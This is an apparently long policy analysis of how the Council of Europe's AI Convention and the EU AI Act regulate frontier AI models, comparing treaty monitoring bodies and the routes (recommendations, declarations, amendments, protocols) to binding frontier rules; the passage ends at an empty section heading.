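EU leaders discussed AI again in Dublin on 13 November, joined by Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026) reports that they talked about how to build a European industry while developing the technology responsibly. Neither von der Leyen's speech nor the summit imposed new legal duties on developers, so in late 2026 the EU's binding frontier rules are still those of the AI Act.

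### How Article 27(2) keeps EU rules in place

Under Article 27(2) of the AI Convention, parties that are EU members must "in their mutual relations, apply European Union rules" on matters the treaty covers (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Lawyers call this a disconnection clause because EU members follow EU law instead of the treaty in their dealings with each other. If Germany and Spain disagreed about how a developer should test a model, they would turn to the AI Act and the Court of Justice.

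The clause does not allow EU rules to undermine the treaty's object and purpose, and the treaty still applies in full between EU members and the treaty's other parties. So the EU could not answer a British or Norwegian complaint by pointing out that its conduct was legal under EU law.

The clause currently applies to nobody. It refers to "Parties which are members of the European Union", and no EU country is going to be a Party, because only the EU itself has ratified. The clause would become important if the EU failed to get its 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties and its members joined individually. A second sentence extends the same treatment to other Parties "to the extent that they are bound by such rules", which is aimed at countries like Norway that adopt EU law without being members.

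The omnibus has created a gap in how the EU will carry out the treaty. In May 2026 the EU declared that it would apply the treaty's detailed duties to companies through the AI Act. Two months later it postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. If the treaty enters into force in April 2027, those rules will start at least eight months after it does. Data protection and equality law will cover part of the gap. The frontier rules already apply, so the delay does not affect them.

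### What the treaty adds for each group of states

For EU members, the treaty adds very little on frontier models. Article 55 and the Code are more specific than the treaty's Article 16 on nearly every point. The treaty would mainly give the EU an international commitment that it could not quietly drop. If a later omnibus abolished the duties on frontier models, the EU would still owe the other Parties some system for managing AI risks, though Article 16 would permit one much weaker than the present rules.

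The AI Act also restricts what EU countries can do by treaty. The Commission's reason for keeping EU countries from ratifying the AI Convention separately would apply even more directly to a treaty on frontier models. The proposal leaves the division of powers over future AI agreements to be assessed case by case, but EU countries such as Germany and Finland may well be unable to join a frontier treaty unless the EU joins or allows them to. Eight of the 12 Council of Europe members that first joined the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models are in this position.

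An EU law takes effect in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein only after a joint committee adds it to the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement and each country brings it into national law. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) marks the omnibus as relevant to the EEA, and Norway consulted in 2025 on a law to introduce the AI Act. Once both steps are complete, companies in these countries will have the same frontier-model duties as companies in the EU, and the treaty will add about as little as it does for EU members. Until then, the treaty offers these countries binding commitments on AI that do not depend on the EEA timetable.

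The treaty could add the most in the United Kingdom, which has no general AI law and whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the developers. Ratification with a declaration like Norway's would commit the government to risk-management measures for companies, though it could meet that commitment without making tests compulsory for every frontier model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, as Stanciuc reported. Ratifying the Council of Europe treaty, which Britain has already signed, would be an easier first step.

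The Swiss government is drafting a law based on the treaty, so the treaty has more influence in Switzerland than in the EU. The law's planned subjects, such as transparency and non-discrimination, come from the treaty, but a law that follows the treaty closely will probably contain no special rules for frontier models.

Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership and will have to adopt the AI Act before it joins. The treaty could bind Ukraine sooner, but the country has chosen "other appropriate measures" for companies, and much of its most advanced AI work is military and therefore exempt.

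Türkiye has not signed the AI Convention, so the treaty adds nothing there yet. The country has no realistic prospect of a vote on EU law because its talks on joining the EU have been frozen for years, but it could sign the convention at any time.

### A regulation compared with a treaty

The practical difference is clearest when a developer finds in testing that its model can hack into power stations, releases the model and leaves the result out of its report to the authorities.

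If a frontier model is on sale in the EU, the AI Office can ask the developer for its test records, and a misleading answer is an offence. The Office can also evaluate the model itself, order the company to add safeguards or withdraw the model, and fine the company, which can then go to court. An EU regulation binds companies directly, so no national parliament has to act first. Enforcement depends little on whether the case embarrasses the developer's own government.

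Under the AI Convention, the developer has no duties of its own. Its government must maintain measures on risk, and the developer has broken the law only if those measures required it to report the test. If they did not, other Parties could complain to that government and raise the matter in the Conference of the Parties, but they could not question the developer, inspect the model or fine anyone.

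A regulation is also quicker to change than the AI Convention, whose amendments need the acceptance of every Party. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force by the end of the following July. The Commission can adjust the compute threshold even faster, through secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Speed is useful for frontier rules, but it also makes them easier to loosen or delay, and the omnibus mostly gave companies more time. A government that had relied on the EU's original timetable for high-risk systems had no way to hold the EU to it.

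The treaty's advantage over an EU regulation is that more countries can accept it. A regulation works because EU countries have agreed that a majority can outvote them and that a court in Luxembourg makes the final rulings. Britain left the EU partly over that arrangement, and Switzerland has spent decades negotiating to avoid it. Both could sign the AI Convention, as could Canada and Japan, because it lets each government choose its own laws and regulators. Many have signed because of that freedom, which also explains why they have promised so little.

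### Whether the AI Act is Europe's real template

In content, the AI Act is clearly the better template for frontier rules. It binds the companies, has a regulator to check them, defines which models it covers and, together with the Code, specifies which risks the companies must test for. The AI Convention does none of this. The Act's main weakness is its thin coverage of models before release, which the treaty largely shares. The Act's territory is also growing, through the EEA and candidate countries that must adopt it. A government outside the EU that wanted good frontier rules quickly could copy Article 55 and the Code into its own law and would hardly need the treaty.

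The usual reply is that non-members would be following rules they had no vote on. In January 2026 a British minister sent Parliament a memorandum on the omnibus, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *EM on proposal to amend EU regulations on AI rules* (2026), but Britain had no say in adopting the changes. Norway's position is in some ways worse, because it is expected to adopt EU market laws after taking part only in the early discussions. Norwegian critics call this "fax democracy", after the machine that used to deliver the new rules from Brussels.

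This objection is stronger for frontier models than for most products. Safety rules for toasters, for example, rarely affect anything a government regards as vital. Governments will want a say in the decisions that frontier rules may cover, such as when a company must withdraw a model that hospitals, banks and ministries all depend on, and who can see the results of tests on cyberweapons.

The AI Convention would give countries outside the EU a vote, but one of limited value. The Conference of the Parties can make recommendations, which are not binding, and even if all 21 current signatories ratified, the EU would hold 27 of the 47 votes. Britain, which has no vote on the EU's stronger rules, would have one vote on the convention's weaker ones.

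The treaty lets countries outside the EU refuse new obligations. A frontier protocol would bind Britain, Switzerland or Türkiye only if they ratified it, so the EU would have to negotiate its contents with them. The EU's own rules would be the sensible starting text, since 27 of the 46 governments already operate under them and most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code.

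## How compliance would be monitored and enforced

Governments outside the EU could copy the EU's rules into a treaty, but they would not have the AI Office that enforces those rules. Under the AI Convention, each government supervises its own companies and reports on its own performance. The Council of Europe has much stricter monitoring systems for prisons, corruption and money laundering, so the negotiators had stronger examples to draw on.

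### What the AI Convention provides

The Conference of the Parties consists of government representatives. Under Article 23 of the Convention, they consult periodically on how well the treaty is working, exchange information, consider changes to the text and recommend how to interpret and apply it. Their recommendations are not binding, but the Convention's Explanatory Report says Parties should take them into account in good faith.

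The treaty sets no minimum number of meetings. The Secretary General convenes the Conference "whenever necessary" and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. The commentary, however, seems to allow a meeting only after such a request. On either reading, a single government cannot call a meeting.

Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter". The Conference decides the format and process. The article does not require anyone to check whether a report is accurate or to publish it.

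Article 26 requires every Party to have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. This is potentially the most useful of these provisions for frontier models, because a government with a leading developer on its territory could hardly claim to have the necessary expertise if none of its staff could evaluate a model.

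However, this independence can be modest. The commentary calls for "a sufficient degree of distance" from the government and parliament, but lets a Party place oversight inside a government body. The overseers also check the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", which in practice means as national law expresses them, so they will find few violations if that law requires little of developers. Hoxtell expects some small states to lack the resources for effective oversight and some larger ones to do the minimum.

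### One government's failure, step by step

Suppose a country becomes a Party on 1 April 2027 and has promised to apply the detailed duties to companies. That October a developer based there releases a frontier model without testing whether it can break into computer networks. The government knows this and does nothing.

The national oversight body reviews the case first. It sits inside the industry ministry and can request documents but cannot test a model. National law requires tests "where appropriate", a phrase copied from the treaty. The developer argues that tests were not appropriate for a general assistant, and the oversight body accepts this. Nobody has suffered harm yet, so no victim can complain.

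The government's first report is due by 1 April 2029, almost 18 months after the release, and the developer has probably replaced the model by then. The report describes the testing law but leaves out the case.

A neighbouring government has learned of the missing tests from the press and wants the Conference to discuss them. If enough Parties agree to meet, they can recommend that developers test all frontier models for hacking ability. This would usefully make "where appropriate" more precise for everyone. But the recommendation would not bind the government at fault, which could block it if the rules of procedure require consensus for recommendations.

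The neighbour can also open a dispute under Article 29, which obliges the two governments to seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. They could go to arbitration or ask the Conference to help, but only if both agree. If the government at fault attends the talks and changes nothing, the process ends. The treaty provides no fine, binding ruling or suspension for a government that fails to carry out the treaty.

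Under general treaty law, the other Parties could respond to a serious breach by suspending the treaty, but this would only release the offending government from its duties. That government could also choose to withdraw. Under Article 35, a withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period, so a notice received on 10 March would take effect on 1 July. A Party could leave within two years of joining without ever submitting a report.

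The first Parties can improve on this through the rules of procedure, which, according to the commentary, must ensure effective follow-up. The rules could require publication of every report, invite comments from campaign groups and include set questions about frontier models. The Conference can also propose ways to bring in outside experts, but it must take these proposals to the Committee of Ministers. Hoxtell reported in November 2025 that the Council of Europe was discussing a standing committee on AI and human rights, which could follow developments and advise the Conference. None of these measures would give anyone a right to inspect a company.

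### Four stronger monitoring bodies

Four Council of Europe bodies check compliance more actively: the anti-torture committee (CPT), the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), the expert group on violence against women (GREVIO) and the committee on money laundering (MONEYVAL).

| Body | Who inspects | Access | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPT | Independent experts, one elected for each state | Entry to any place where a public authority holds people, private interviews, files | Confidential report and talks, then a public statement if the state will not cooperate or improve |
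| GRECO | Experts from other member states | Questionnaire and a visit arranged with the government | Repeated compliance reports and pressure from the other members |
| GREVIO | Up to 15 independent experts | State report, evidence from campaign groups, usually a visit | Published report, then recommendations from the Parties |
| MONEYVAL | Assessors from other members, with MONEYVAL's own staff | Documents, and a visit with interviews of officials and banks | Published ratings, closer follow-up, possible referral to a global body that lists weak countries |

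The CPT has by far the strongest right of access. In 2025 it made 22 visits to 20 countries and inspected 74 prisons and 69 law enforcement establishments, according to the Council of Europe's *35th General Report* (2026). Fourteen of the visits were outside the regular schedule, some of them in rapid response to events. Its mandate includes military detention facilities, so a site's connection with the armed forces does not automatically keep inspectors out.

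In return for this access, the CPT keeps its reports confidential unless the government concerned agrees to publish them. By the end of 2025, the committee had sent about 520 reports to current member states, and all but 23 were public. Twenty countries have agreed in advance that every future report can be published.

The CPT does not publish a compliance rate, and its findings are mixed. Allegations of police violence are falling in many countries, but in one prison the inspectors found four people in a cell of 6 square metres, although the committee's minimum is 4 square metres per person. In November 2025 its president went to Dublin to press ministers on recommendations, many of which were years old.

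If a state refuses to cooperate or to improve, the anti-torture committee can make a public statement by a two-thirds vote of its members (the Council of Europe's *Public statements* page). It did so only 12 times between 1992 and the end of 2024. In July 2024 it issued a statement on Azerbaijan's "outright refusal" to cooperate (the Council of Europe's *Anti-torture Committee (CPT) issues public statement on Azerbaijan*). Its inspectors returned to Azerbaijan in September 2025 and visited police stations and prisons. Publicity may have helped, but one case is not enough to establish that it was the reason.

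GRECO provides the best figures on compliance. It has 48 members, including the United States and Kazakhstan, according to Politis' *GRECO's 2025 Report Cites Cyprus Reforms as Examples of Good Practice*. It evaluates members in rounds, each on one subject, and keeps reviewing a country until it has implemented enough of the recommendations. By the end of 2025, states had fully or partly implemented 69.6% of the fifth-round recommendations on central governments, up from 63% a year earlier, the Council of Europe announced in June 2026. For law enforcement agencies, the figure rose from 71.7% to 77.2%.

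Counting recommendations as "fully or partly" implemented can hide how few were fully implemented. GRECO found that the Romanian authorities had fully implemented two of 26 recommendations, partly implemented 22 and ignored two, according to Agerpres' *Romania has fully implemented two of 26 recommendations* (2025). Romania's compliance rate is therefore 92% if partial implementation counts and 8% if it doesn't. Finland had fully implemented 11 of its 14 recommendations when GRECO closed the procedure in February 2026, as Agence Europe's *Council of Europe’s anti-corruption group welcomes Finland’s progress* reports.

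GRECO is also slow. Its fourth round, on members of parliament, judges and prosecutors, began in 2012 and has reached almost 90% on the combined measure. Members of parliament have the most left to do, perhaps because they must vote for limits on themselves. In July 2025 GRECO judged Portugal's compliance with recommendations from 2015 "globally unsatisfactory" and responded by asking for another progress report by March 2026 (eucrim's *GRECO's Recent Compliance Reports*).

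GREVIO monitors the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's 2011 treaty on violence against women. Its experts establish the facts and publish a report, and a separate committee of the treaty's Parties then recommends what the government should do. The AI Convention has an equivalent of that committee, its Conference, but no equivalent of GREVIO, so the Conference would base its recommendations on what governments chose to report. GREVIO can also open an urgent inquiry, though it needs the state's consent to visit during one. It does not publish an overall compliance rate. Its first full report on Ukraine, the Council of Europe's *Ukraine* (2026), appeared on 4 September 2026, nearly four years after the treaty took effect there, although the war must explain some of the delay.

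MONEYVAL differs from the other three because a bad result can cost a country money. It applies the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a global body, and gives each country one set of ratings for whether it has the right laws and another for whether they work. A country with poor ratings can end up on the FATF's "grey list", a warning to banks worldwide to take more care with it. Malta was on the list from June 2021 to June 2022, after a critical MONEYVAL report in 2019. Kida and Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. They studied emerging and developing economies, so the effect on a rich country could be smaller.

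Rating a country's laws separately from their results would suit frontier models well. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries worldwide had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that they did much worse in practice. A government could similarly pass a good law on model testing and have nobody able to judge the tests.

### What the European Court of Human Rights can and cannot do

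The European Court of Human Rights rules only on the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, so it cannot order a government to file a report under the AI Convention or settle a dispute about what Article 16 of the AI Convention means.

Individuals would struggle to bring a case under the European Convention on Human Rights before any harm occurs, but a state can bring a case against another state without being a victim itself. A government worried about its neighbour's laboratories could use this route, although such cases are rare and usually take years, and the Court limits states' responsibility for harm abroad.

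The Court cannot hear a case against the EU, the only signatory to have ratified the AI Convention, because the EU has not joined the 1950 convention. Someone who thought the AI Office had neglected a dangerous model would have to go to the EU's own courts.

The monitoring bodies and the Court often reinforce each other. Judges rely on the CPT's reports as evidence of prison conditions, though they do not always adopt its standards. In *Muršić v Croatia* (2016), the Court used a minimum of 3 square metres per prisoner in shared cells, rather than the CPT's 4, and explained why. An AI case would have no comparable record from independent inspectors, so the judges would have to rely on what the developer, the government and the applicant's experts told them.

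When the Court finds a violation, the Committee of Ministers supervises how the state responds. This supervision is slow and sometimes fails. The Court ruled in 2019 that Türkiye should release Osman Kavala, a businessman and campaigner, and in 2022 that it had failed to comply. Türkiye kept him in prison in the years that followed. Most governments pay compensation and change at least some of their laws after losing, so a judgment has far more effect than a recommendation from the Conference would.

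National courts may matter more than Strasbourg in enforcing the AI Convention. Hoxtell suggests that a judge could use the treaty when applying domestic law, for instance to stop an AI system from overriding human decisions. How far judges can rely on the treaty will depend on each country's constitution.

### Whether monitoring changes what governments do

In the largest review of the evidence, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties in many fields. They ran a meta-analysis, which combines results statistically, on the 82 studies of higher quality. They found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not.

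The study also found that, among the treaty features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. The AI Convention is a human rights treaty without enforcement mechanisms, so it belongs to the group with the worst record.

This is not conclusive evidence about every monitoring system. Governments choose which treaties to join, and those that already behave well may join first, so it is hard to separate a treaty's effect from what would have happened anyway. Many of the studies also compare countries that ratified with countries that did not, which provides less evidence on whether inspectors who return year after year achieve more than a reporting duty does.

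Respect for human rights is particularly hard to measure. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors have become stricter and better informed, so a country can improve and still get the same score. After correcting for this, he found that respect for human rights had clearly improved in recent decades. In later work he found a positive link between ratifying human rights treaties and complying with them. This weakens the negative result for human rights treaties, though the link does not prove that the treaties caused the improvement.

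Even reporting can have some effect. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), a study of the UN Convention against Torture by Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons, found that states which repeatedly reported and were reviewed tended to reduce torture. But a committee of independent experts questions those states, and campaign groups often supply evidence against them. The AI Convention guarantees neither expert questioning nor outside evidence, so its Parties would have to write something similar into the rules of procedure before they could expect the same benefit.

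*International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (Helfer and Voeten, 2014) compared the timing of the Strasbourg Court's rulings on LGBT rights with reforms across Europe. It found that a ruling against one country made similar reforms more likely in others. Binding judgments can therefore influence governments that were not part of the case. No one has yet shown that recommendations from a body like the Conference have the same effect.

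GRECO's rising percentages are weaker evidence, because there is no comparable group of countries without GRECO. But its recommendations clearly lead to some changes. For example, according to Agerpres, GRECO described a 2025 Romanian law on the conduct of government members as crucial to completing several recommendations. Over several years, persistent outside attention can probably get a willing government to finish reforms it would otherwise have put off. A frontier treaty would also have to work quickly on reluctant governments.

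### What happened when Türkiye and Russia left

Türkiye was the first country to ratify the Istanbul Convention, in March 2012. In March 2021 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan withdrew the country by presidential decision, without a vote in parliament. The government said that campaigners had used the treaty to "normalise" homosexuality. The withdrawal took effect on 1 July 2021 and ended GREVIO's monitoring of the country.

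Withdrawal from the AI Convention also takes effect three to four months after a government gives notice. That is short compared with the time needed to develop a frontier model, so a government could withdraw when a national developer was close to a breakthrough and be free of its treaty duties before the release. Domestic politics could also lead a country to withdraw for reasons that had little to do with how well the treaty worked.

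Türkiye kept some obligations after leaving the Istanbul Convention. It is still a member of the Council of Europe and subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which had already held in *Opuz v Turkey* (2009) that the state must protect women from domestic violence. A country that left the AI Convention would likewise keep its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Court has no comparable judgment about frontier models to build on.

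Russia's case was different because the Council of Europe expelled it on 16 March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Six months later the 1950 convention stopped binding Russia, and the Court could no longer hear complaints about what Russia did after that date. Russia remained bound by the anti-torture treaty but stopped cooperating with the CPT.

Cooperation had been poor before that. The CPT sent Russia 27 reports on visits between 1998 and 2021, and Russia allowed four to be published. The other 23 remain secret, as many as all 46 current member states together have withheld. In the Council of Europe's *Public statement concerning the Russian Federation* (2024), the committee's fifth such statement about the country, it condemned Russia's "ongoing failure to cooperate". The Council of Europe suggested that Russia could show its commitment by publishing the remaining reports.

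The Russian Foreign Ministry called the anti-torture committee an instrument in an "anti-Russia campaign" and offered to resume dialogue once Russia could again have a representative on it. In October 2025 Russia gave notice that it would leave the anti-torture treaty on 1 November 2026. The committee's president noted that no independent body from outside Russia can now monitor its prisons.

The AI Convention could produce a similar dispute. Under Article 23(8), the Conference may restrict the participation of a Party that the Council of Europe has expelled for seriously violating its basic principles. The Party would still owe reports to a body in which it could no longer fully participate, and it could use this as an excuse to stop sending them. The clause is probably still right, because without it a government that had broken with the organisation's principles could help write the rules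 for everyone else. However, the Conference could not use the clause against a Party merely for neglecting its AI duties.

The Council of Europe also lost a large financial contributor when it excluded Russia. Hoxtell's interviewees doubted whether the organisation would have the money to manage the AI Convention and promote it over the long term.

### What checking frontier models would require

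A model's ability to help with a cyberattack is harder to measure than the size of a cell, which a CPT inspector can check against the 4-square-metre standard with a tape measure. Testers may need weeks, a lot of computing power and the skill to bring out the model's full abilities. An unskilled team could mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

The Council of Europe does not have such teams. The CPT's secretariat lists 28 people, including assistants and communications staff, and supports inspections in all 46 member states. The EU's AI Office is understaffed, but its evaluation unit alone has more people than that. The CPT also needed extra money from governments to make four of its 22 visits in 2025. A monitoring body for frontier models would have to pay for secure computers as well as engineers.

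It would also need access that no existing Council of Europe body has. The CPT's rights apply where a public authority holds people, but private companies develop frontier models. National law would have to let inspectors enter a company's offices, run their own tests on its models, including unreleased ones, and read the records of earlier tests. The CPT's right to interview prisoners in private would be worth adapting for employees, who may know about failed tests that their managers left out of the records. Even with these powers, inspectors could enter only companies in countries that had joined.

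Companies and governments would worry about what inspectors might take away, since a laboratory's files contain trade secrets and its test results can include instructions useful to an attacker. Inspectors should therefore work on the company's secure systems and never hold a copy of the model weights. GRECO's and MONEYVAL's practice of sending experts from other governments would be hard to copy, because a state may not want officials from a rival economy inside its leading laboratory. Independent experts or permanent international staff would be easier to accept, as long as they had security clearance and no financial interest in a competitor.

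Confidentiality has helped the CPT get into places that governments would prefer to hide, but governments can abuse it, as Russia has. For frontier models, it would be better to keep the technical details secret and publish the conclusion automatically. The public and the other Parties would learn that a model had failed a test for cyberattack ability, but not how to reproduce the attack.

The existing evaluation cycles are too slow, because a report that took two years would describe a model that few people still used. The CPT's unscheduled visits are a better precedent. At the end of each visit, its delegation gives ministers its first findings and lists any urgent measures, long before the full report is ready. Inspectors of frontier models could do the same before a planned release.

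Inspectors' early findings help only if someone can act on them. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) cannot order a prison to close, and international AI inspectors would be unlikely to get the power to stop a model's release, so a national authority would need that power. Article 26 of the Convention requires oversight bodies to have the powers necessary for their task, but it does not clearly include the power to stop a release. A new inspection body would therefore be of little use unless the agreement creating it also required governments to give their regulators that power.

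## How binding rules for frontier models could be added

The AI Convention does not explicitly give regulators the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Governments that want their regulators to have this power would have to build on the treaty or write a new one. The table lists five ways to do so, starting with the weakest, with time estimates based on earlier Council of Europe treaties.

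| Route | Who proposes it | Who decides | Whom it binds | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation by the Conference of the Parties | The Parties | The Parties, under voting rules they have yet to write | Nobody | Months, once the Conference exists |
| Stronger declaration on private companies | One government | The same government | That state, until it changes the declaration | Weeks, plus any new national law |
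| Amendment under Article 28 | A Party, the Conference or the Committee of Ministers | The Committee of Ministers, then every Party | All Parties | Years, and one Party can stop it |
| Protocol | Usually a member government or the Conference | The Committee of Ministers adopts the text, then each state decides for itself | States that ratify it | About four years at best |
| Separate convention | Usually a member government | As for a protocol | States that ratify it, even if they stay out of the AI Convention | Five years or more |

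The Committee of Ministers has a role in the last three routes, and all 46 member governments sit on it, including those that have not joined the AI Convention. It normally adopts treaty texts by two-thirds of the votes cast, which means 31 votes if every government votes. The 27 EU governments have exactly that many together with Iceland, Moldova, Norway and Türkiye, the non-EU members behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. These 31 could adopt a frontier protocol over the objections of the other 15 governments, but could not make any of them ratify it.

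### Recommendations and declarations

The Conference of the Parties could recommend that governments always treat testing of frontier models as "appropriate" under Article 16. The Council of Europe's commentary describes such a recommendation as "a joint expression of opinion by the Parties", which has some legal value even though it isn't binding. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that non-binding recommendations can help to interpret a treaty if its members adopted them unanimously or by consensus. It gave much less weight to resolutions that Japan, the defendant, had not supported. A modest recommendation that every Party accepts may therefore carry more weight in a dispute than a strict one that some Parties oppose.

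The Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime used this method in 2012, when their committee agreed that the treaty's 2001 definition of a "computer system" covered smartphones and tablets. No parliament had to vote. The AI Convention's Parties could settle some open questions in the same way, such as whether a laboratory makes a model "available for use" when it gives the model to its own staff. But they could not use a recommendation to create reporting deadlines or inspectors. They would also have to wait, because the Conference cannot exist before April 2027 and has a year after that to agree its rules.

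Declarations are quicker. Several governments could agree on the wording and all file it on the same day, promising to apply the treaty's detailed duties to companies and to require tests before any frontier model is released. The EU's declaration, found in the Dutch database's entry for the Council of Europe treaty, is a precedent for adding such detail because it names the AI Act as the means of carrying out the promise. Article 22 also lets Parties give more protection than the treaty requires.

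The weakness of matching declarations is that any of these governments could later change its own without asking the others, and a company deciding where to build its next laboratory would know this. Still, they are probably the best step until something stronger is ready, because they would push each government to write the national law that a protocol would need anyway.

### Amendments and the veto

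Article 28 of the Council of Europe's treaty sets out the amendment procedure. If a Party or the Committee of Ministers proposes a change, the Conference gives an opinion on it. The Committee of Ministers may then approve the text and send it to the Parties. The amendment takes effect on the 30th day after every Party has accepted it.

A government can therefore block an amendment by doing nothing, and every new ratification adds another government that can do so. If Canada and Japan ratified, they would have no vote in the Committee of Ministers but could veto an amendment it had approved. Serbia, by contrast, has a vote there although it has not signed the treaty.

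According to the Council of Europe's commentary, Article 28 is mainly for "relatively minor changes of a procedural and technical character", while major changes could be made through amending protocols. Frontier rules would be a larger change than Article 28 was meant for. The drafters required unanimity so that all Parties would have an equal say and the treaty would develop in the same way everywhere.

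A single state can hold up a Council of Europe protocol that every member state must ratify. Protocol No. 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which was meant to help the Court deal with its backlog, was such a protocol. It opened for signature in May 2004, and by late 2006 only Russia had not ratified it. Russia held out until 2010. In May 2009 the other governments got around the delay by opening Protocol No. 14bis, which contained the most urgent reforms, needed only three ratifications and applied only to states that accepted it. It entered into force that October, so the Council of Europe can act quickly when a text is short and the governments supporting it want it soon.

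A less strict amendment rule is possible. Under the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, the Committee of Ministers can decide unanimously that an amendment will take effect after three years unless a Party objects. Three years is far too long for a list of model tests, but under this rule a government can't block an amendment simply by failing to act. The AI Convention has no equivalent.

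### What four earlier treaties suggest about a protocol

An additional protocol avoids the veto because it binds only the states that ratify it. The AI Convention has no article on protocols, but Article 23 lets the Parties consider "supplementation", and the preamble mentions "further instruments". An early draft of the preamble, published by the Council of Europe, had "further binding or non-binding instruments", and the shorter final wording leaves both possible.

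The clause is politically useful because a government that proposes a protocol can point out that every signatory accepted a text that anticipated additions. It hardly matters legally, since states can conclude a new treaty whether or not an earlier one provides for it.

Four precedents give an idea of how long a protocol might take.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Ratifications needed | Ratifications so far | In force |
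|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol banning human cloning, to the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine | 12 January 1998 | 5, including 4 member states | About two dozen | 1 March 2001 |
| Amending protocol to data protection Convention 108 | 10 October 2018 | At first all Parties, now 38 | 34 (May 2026) | No |
| Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime | 12 May 2022 | 5 | 4 (autumn 2026) | No |
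| Protocol on recovering criminal assets, to the Warsaw Convention | 14 October 2026 | 5, including 3 member states | None in the first weeks | No |

The cloning protocol is an encouraging precedent. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Less than a year later, the Council of Europe opened the *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) for signature in Paris, although its parent treaty, the Oviedo Convention, did not take effect until December 1999. The AI Convention's missing ratifications are therefore no reason to put off drafting a frontier protocol.

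But the negotiators had an easy subject. The protocol's core is a single sentence banning the creation of genetically identical human beings, so the negotiators needed no tests, inspectors or technical definitions, and they faced no industry that made money from the practice. Even so, a treaty of this kind can easily lack the country with the most relevant science. The United Kingdom, where Dolly was born, joined neither the Oviedo Convention nor the protocol, although it banned reproductive cloning under its own law in 2001. Germany also stayed out of both.

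Ratifications also came slowly after the protocol took effect. Bulgaria ratified in 2006 and Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2015. Denmark signed on the first day but has never ratified (Overheid.nl, *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*). The parent treaty is still gaining members, with Armenia ratifying it in October 2025 (Council of Europe, *Chart of signatures and ratifications*, 2025).

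The data protection protocol shows that amending protocols, which change the original treaty instead of adding to it, can take years to enter into force. The ministers adopted the text in May 2018, and its negotiators wanted every Party to Convention 108 to accept it. If that didn't happen within five years, 38 ratifications would be enough to bring it into force among the countries that had ratified. The Council of Europe counted 31 in September 2024, and Moldova became the 34th in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). At that pace of three ratifications in 20 months, the remaining four would take until the summer of 2028, almost ten years after the protocol opened for signature.

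The cybercrime protocol most resembles a frontier protocol because it requires governments to change their laws on private companies. For example, it lets investigators in one country ask an internet company in another directly for a customer's details. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories, 22 of which signed on the first day. Only Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica have ratified it. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany have signed but not ratified. Moldova may become the fifth country to ratify, since Moldpres' *Moldova to have additional tools to combat cybercrime* reports that the government has approved a draft decision to do so. If Moldova ratified in December 2026, the protocol would take effect in April 2027, nearly five years after it opened for signature.

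The criminal-asset protocol is too new to show much about ratification. Georgia, Greece, Hungary, Luxembourg, Monaco, Montenegro, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it at the opening (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe explained beforehand that it needs five ratifications, three of them from member states, as the AI Convention does. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), which runs to 9 November, lists no ratification of this protocol or of the other three treaties that month.

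The newest protocol shows that the formal steps need little time. The Parliamentary Assembly gave its opinion on 23 April 2026, the ministers adopted the protocol on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), and the signing ceremony followed five months later. Nearly all the delay in Council of Europe treaties comes from drafting and ratification.

If governments began work on a frontier protocol in January 2027 and matched the cloning protocol's pace at every stage, it would open for signature around the end of that year and bind its first Parties in early 2031. Frontier rules are much more complicated than a ban on cloning, so the cybercrime protocol's pace is more likely. Negotiators could save time by requiring only three ratifications, as Protocol No. 14bis did, and by letting states apply the text provisionally while their parliaments consider it.

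### When a separate convention would be worth the trouble

A separate convention could admit states that do not want to join the AI Convention. Its negotiators could define its scope from the beginning, without having to work around the research exclusion or the choice Article 3 gives governments about private companies. They could also drop the requirement to tie every danger to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

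A protocol can do most of this too. Its Parties can accept wider duties among themselves than the AI Convention imposes, as long as the text makes that clear. A protocol could also use the existing Conference and staff, whereas a new convention would need its own arrangements. Neither could cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's Statute excludes it. Under either, EU countries would probably need the EU to join or to authorise them to join.

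A separate convention therefore makes sense mainly if an important government would accept safety rules but refuses to join a human rights treaty. Otherwise, it would take longer to achieve much the same result.

### How the European Pharmacopoeia stays up to date

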